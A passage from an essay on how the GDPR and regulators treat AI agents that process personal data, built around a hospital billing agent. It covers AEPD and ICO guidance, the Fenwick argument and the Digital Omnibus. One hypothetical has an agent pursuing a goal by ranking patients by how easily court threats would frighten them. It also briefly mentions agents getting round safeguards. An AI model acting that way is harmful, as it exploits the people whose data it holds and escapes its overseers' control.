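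An assessment of an agent also goes out of date quickly, since the provider may replace the model within months. The AEPD suggests "golden testing", in which an organisation compares the system's current output with a fixed set of cases whose correct results are known. The hospital could ask the agent the question about Moreno's invoice after each update and check that the query still fetches four values. It would also have to act on the results, which France Travail failed to do with its own assessments.

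### How much the user has to answer for

In its October advice, the AEPD reminds users that they may be responsible for actions they have allowed their agent to take. Its February guidelines list shifting all responsibility to the user as a threat. The two positions are compatible because the guidelines exclude domestic use, whereas the advice is mainly for people who connect their own email, calendar and payments, and who may well have to pay for a flight they let an agent book.

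According to Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, the last part of the AEPD's advice tells employees to use only the assistants their organisation has authorised and not to connect work documents to a personal account. The organisation remains responsible for data about clients and patients. The clerk who asked about Moreno's invoice therefore has rules to follow, but the hospital is responsible for the query.

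The ICO and the AEPD differ in how much emphasis they put on suppliers. The ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge to apply governance rules to an agent, or to deal with problems when it works at a speed or complexity they can't follow. It wants suppliers to practise good governance before the sale and to make sure that a system suits its customers. The AEPD puts more of the burden on the controller, which must decide how much autonomy the agent gets in each activity, base that decision on evidence and document it. Users may set their own limits on top of the organisation's. For example, a hospital clerk could make the agent ask before it opens any doctor's note, but could not switch off a check that the hospital requires.

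The text of the GDPR is closer to the AEPD's emphasis. It imposes duties on controllers and processors, but recital 78 only encourages software makers to take data protection into account. A vendor that sells the hospital an agent to run on its own machines, and never handles patient data, has almost no direct duties under the GDPR, so the hospital has to secure what it needs by contract. The AEPD wants providers to offer features including an activity history, an immediate stop and confirmation before high-impact actions, and Hennis turns these features into a checklist for buyers.

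### Whether an agent can earn wider access

The ICO reports, but does not adopt, the suggestion that an agent could gain access to more data by proving that it works. The AEPD comes closer to endorsing the idea, describing an "incremental approach" in which an organisation introduces agents gradually, starting with lower-risk processing and limited cases. It similarly advises private users to begin with small, reversible tasks and, as Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported, to avoid permanent authorisations. The AEPD makes an exception for those that are really necessary and whose scope the user understands.

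The AEPD's approach adds tasks, each with its own need for data. This differs from giving an agent more data for the same task because it has performed well. If explaining a rejected invoice takes four of 80 values, 10,000 correct explanations do not make the other 76 necessary. A good record can justify less supervision. The AEPD wants controls that adjust an agent's autonomy to the impact and risk of each activity, so a hospital could stop requiring approval for a kind of query that had caused no trouble for a year, while limiting the agent to the same columns.

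The AEPD also mentions an observation mode, in which an agent watches how people work before it adapts its responses. This may require wide access from the start, even though it sounds cautious. An agent that watched the billing clerks' screens for a month would see every record they opened and how each clerk worked. The hospital would need a purpose and a lawful basis for that too, and the agent might learn as much from a few dozen invented invoices.

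### Enforcement so far

No official announcement shows that a data protection authority has fined an organisation for what its own AI agent queried. The two most relevant Spanish announcements concern other situations.

On 14 September 2026 the AEPD reported the first breach notification in which an attacker had apparently used an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses, logged in, and could then change personal data and open invoices. The AEPD had not yet analysed this account, which came from the affected organisation, and had not found the organisation at fault. It also said that a single notification does not establish a trend. The case concerns security against other people's agents.

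The other announcement, the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026), describes a formal warning sent in September to a company that was considering an AI tool to screen job applicants' CVs. The AEPD did not present the tool as an agent, but Article 58 of the GDPR allows authorities to issue such warnings about any intended processing that is likely to break the law. A hospital could therefore receive one before its billing agent had run any queries.

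Regulators have also sought voluntary commitments from companies. The Data Protection Commission distinguishes its voluntary supervision from formal inquiries, and its December statement on private messages reports commitments. In October the ICO announced that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Commitments can change products faster than a fine that a company contests for years, but they leave no reasoned decision that a hospital could apply to its own agent, so the hospital still has to rely on the cases about employees with too much access.

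## The argument that these principles cannot govern open-ended agents

*When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) disputes regulators' assumption that existing data protection principles can govern agents. The paper, by two law professors and a company lawyer, argues that there is a "profound and growing mismatch" between autonomous machines and privacy law. It focuses on agents that pursue open-ended objectives, revise their own goals and adapt with little human oversight.

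In their view, two assumptions behind the GDPR and California's privacy act fail for such agents. One is that organisations can tell personal data from other data, a distinction they think breaks down when an agent draws on a lot of context. The billing agent poses little difficulty here, because a patient's row is plainly personal data. When an agent can link harmless-looking data to a person, that data becomes personal too, so the GDPR covers more of what the agent does.

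The other assumption is that somebody can determine in advance what the data are for. Fenwick and colleagues consider consent and purpose limitation "functionally obsolete" when an agent's intent is too fluid and unpredictable for that. Spelled out, the argument about purpose limitation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The law requires an organisation to fix its purpose before it processes personal data.
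2. An open-ended agent settles how it uses data while it works.
3. The agent's processing therefore cannot comply.

### A purpose can cover a class of tasks

The first premise is broadly right, but the argument depends on a stricter requirement than the law imposes. Article 5 requires a specified purpose, not a list of steps. "Investigating rejected claims" is specific enough, even though nobody knows in advance which claims insurers will reject or which records will explain why. In the Digi case, the CJEU described the purpose of the company's test copy as running tests and correcting errors, which is also a class of tasks.

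The GDPR also has a compatibility test, in Article 6(4), for uses that nobody planned. The test is weak for agents because a person has to apply it before the new use begins, and an agent may not pause for that review.

Fenwick and colleagues write about the agent's intent, but purpose limitation under the GDPR depends on the controller's purpose. If the hospital has decided that the agent may use patient data only to investigate rejected claims, the purpose is settled even if the agent's plan is unpredictable. The agent might not keep to that purpose, but the GDPR already makes the hospital responsible for ensuring that it does.

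A defender of the argument could cite recital 33, which accepts that researchers often cannot fully identify their purpose when they collect data and therefore lets people consent to areas of research. The legislators evidently knew that some uses are open-ended, but they made this concession for scientific research that meets recognised ethical standards, so a billing office can hardly rely on it.

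### Choosing a query and choosing a goal

The second premise is true of how agents choose their methods. The billing agent may run a second query because the first did not return a useful result, and nobody wrote either query in advance. Human staff improvise too, as when a clerk with an incomplete claim looks through the file without a plan, and hospitals have long had to apply purpose limitation to clerks. The hospital also chooses the agent's tools, data and limits. If the agent's account can read only 12 columns, and religion is not one of them, no query the model writes can retrieve a patient's religion.

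Some agents have more freedom to decide how data are used. Suppose the hospital tells an agent to reduce unpaid bills by a tenth this quarter and lets it run for weeks. The agent might first send reminders, then search doctors' notes for patients who have found work, and then rank patients by how easily a threat of court action would frighten them. All three serve the goal, but only the reminders clearly fit the reason the hospital collected the data, and the wording of the goal does not distinguish them from the other two.

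This agent resembles the kind Fenwick and colleagues describe much more than an agent that explains rejected invoices does. Even so, the hospital gave it the notes and decided to leave it unsupervised.

If both premises hold for a particular agent, the hospital is not allowed to use it on patient data. To conclude that purpose limitation is obsolete, one would also have to show that people would lose more by going without such agents than by giving up the principle. That is a policy judgement and needs evidence of the agents' benefits.

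### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

The comparison with clerks is imperfect because an agent works much faster. A clerk who tends to open doctors' notes unnecessarily might do so a few times a day. An agent with the same tendency could open one for each of March's 1,200 rejected invoices overnight. That is a good reason to set firmer limits on an agent than on a clerk, such as stopping it after 50 notes, but it doesn't show that limits are impossible.

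An agent's planning is also opaque, and a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. But an auditor can often tell from a log of what the agent read and did with the data whether it stayed within its purpose.

Broad purposes are the most serious difficulty. If a purpose may cover a class of tasks, a hospital can choose a class so wide that every request fits. One check is to list some plausible requests and see which ones the purpose would exclude. "Investigating rejected claims" excludes a search for donors, a question about a neighbour's illness and a comparison of clerks' productivity, while "supporting hospital operations" might exclude only the question about the neighbour.

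A hospital that wants one assistant for all its staff therefore faces a dilemma. If the purposes are narrow enough to exclude anything, they will block some requests that staff expected the assistant to handle, but a purpose wide enough to cover every request is not specified. The hospital can partly avoid this by treating the assistant as many agents in one. A member of staff would pick one of, say, 30 listed tasks, the software would load the permissions for that task, and any other request would go to a person. Such an assistant could still be very useful, but it would no longer be open-ended in Fenwick and colleagues' sense. The GDPR can accommodate an agent with many abilities only if its uses of personal data are limited.

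### Keep the law, change it, or control each use

One response is to **apply the law as it is** and refuse any deployment that cannot comply. The Spanish and UK regulators take roughly this position when they treat agents as a means of processing for which the organisation remains responsible. In the wider debate about AI and the GDPR, *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, urges legislators to reject the Commission's proposed changes entirely. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected to exceptions for a single technology because the GDPR is meant to be technologically neutral. Neither was discussing agents in particular, but Latvia's point applies to them. If the law were more lenient towards agents, a hospital could avoid a rule by giving a clerk's work to an agent.

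This response may be too expensive for small organisations. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) finds that the GDPR's compliance costs are largely fixed, so they weigh more heavily on smaller organisations. A large hospital can afford to build 30 sets of permissions, but a village practice may not be able to, and would then have to do without the agent.

CERRE, a Brussels research centre, recommends a targeted, risk-based adaptation of the GDPR in the longer term, in a report that had support or input from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, among others. It wants the law to better distinguish processing that serves both users and developers from processing that puts people's rights at real risk. Under that approach, explaining Moreno's rejected invoice would be easy to justify, since she benefits too, but the search for donors would not be. However, someone would still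 have to know a query's purpose to decide whose interests it serves.

CERRE also rejects the idea of a fundamental mismatch. It starts from the hypothesis that data protection and AI innovation "are not inherently in conflict", and concludes that reform should leave the GDPR's foundational concepts unchanged. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports new AI provisions but is more concerned with enforcement. It argues that the authorities have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would also read new exemptions narrowly.

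A third response is to **control actual uses** and rely less on purposes written in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this "action control" and divides an agent's authority into four parts. Ordinary access control covers only the first, and action control covers the other three at the moment the agent acts. For the billing agent, the parts could look like this.

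| Part of the agent's authority | What the hospital could allow |
|---|---|
| Data access | Reading 12 columns for patients with unsettled bills |
| Inference | Concluding that a policy has expired, but not that a patient is a bad payer |
| Tools | Using the invoice lookup, but not the email system |
| Actions | Drafting a corrected claim for a clerk to send |

The limit on inference is the most useful addition, because database permissions cannot express it. It is also the hardest to enforce, because software can stop the agent from writing "bad payer" in a record but cannot reliably stop a model from drawing that conclusion from data in its context window.

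Action control could not replace purpose limitation on its own. The hospital must already know what it is using patients' data for before it can decide that the agent may not judge how they pay. Even the runtime monitor C-Trace compares each tool call with purposes declared beforehand. If purposes emerged only from use, the hospital could also no longer tell patients in advance why it was reading their records.

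### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, is the most advanced attempt to change the law. The Commission promised that it would bring "immediate relief to businesses, public administrations, and citizens alike" and boost competitiveness (quoted in Privacy World, *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR*, 2026). *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. Three of the proposed changes could affect agents.

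The first concerns the **definition of personal data**. The Commission wanted the definition to depend on who holds the data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify anyone from it. It presented this as following the CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. The EDPB and the EDPS disagreed in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*, they argued that the change went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026) adds that they supported the aim of simplification but regretted the lack of a full impact assessment.

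The member states kept the definition but brought part of the idea back in a new Article 25a. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people concerned. A processor, however, would always be subject to the GDPR.

The second change, the Commission's proposed Article 88c, would confirm that an organisation can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. An agent that queries a database is presumably an AI system in operation, but CERRE points out that the proposal does not define "operation". The organisation would still have to pass a balancing test and show safeguards, including data minimisation, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The clause is meant to provide legal certainty. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that organisations often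 find it difficult to rely on legitimate interests for AI today.

In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states had rejected this clause, but in October they restored it as Article 88bis. The supervisors had seen no need for the clause. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, if legislators kept it, the supervisors wanted more clarity on the balancing test and the right to object, and greater transparency.

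Critics disagree about how much the clause would do. Max Schrems's organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that it would make almost any processing lawful "in the context of AI". *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary from June, expects little practical benefit for companies, because they can already invoke legitimate interests and would still need to assess each case. The commentary is more convincing on the balancing test, since Cornelißen reports that Article 88bis refers to the existing ground in Article 6(1)(f), which includes that test. But noyb has identified a real danger in the wording. If organisations came to treat operating AI as a purpose in itself, the purpose they recorded would be as uninformative as "answering staff questions".

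Third, the Commission proposed an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI when removing sensitive data is not feasible. In the member states' version, as Cornelißen describes it, sensitive data may remain in training data only incidentally. An organisation that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's output and away from third parties.

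None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Germany's main complaint, according to Cornelißen, was weak protection for trade secrets. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments there to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in Parliament had paused because of a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP. The confederation wants the simplification to go further.

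### What the Omnibus would change for the billing agent

The member states' version would barely affect the question about Ana Moreno's invoice.

| Subject | Effect on the hospital and its model provider |
|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | None for the hospital, which can identify its patients. A provider acting as a processor would stay under the GDPR even if it received only coded rows |
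| Legitimate interests | Little for a private hospital, which can rely on them already, and none for a public hospital relying on its public task |
| Sensitive data | None, because the hospital recorded the health data deliberately and a live query is not training |

The Commission's broader exception for sensitive data would not help much either. The hospital can remove the religion column from the agent's view in minutes, so it could not argue that removal is infeasible. The member states' duty to delete sensitive data makes even less sense for doctors' notes, which a hospital has to keep.

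The query for four values would still be lawful, and the query for 24,000 would still breach data minimisation. Article 88bis might give the fundraiser a lawful basis for running the agent, but it would not make a search for donors compatible with the reason patients gave their details, or provide an exception for health data.

The member states' text might widen the right to object. Cornelißen reads it as extending the right to all processing by AI, whatever the lawful basis, whereas noyb thinks it only repeats existing rights. If Cornelißen is right, Moreno could object to the agent reading her row even if the hospital relied on its contract with her. If her objection succeeded, a clerk would have to handle her invoice.
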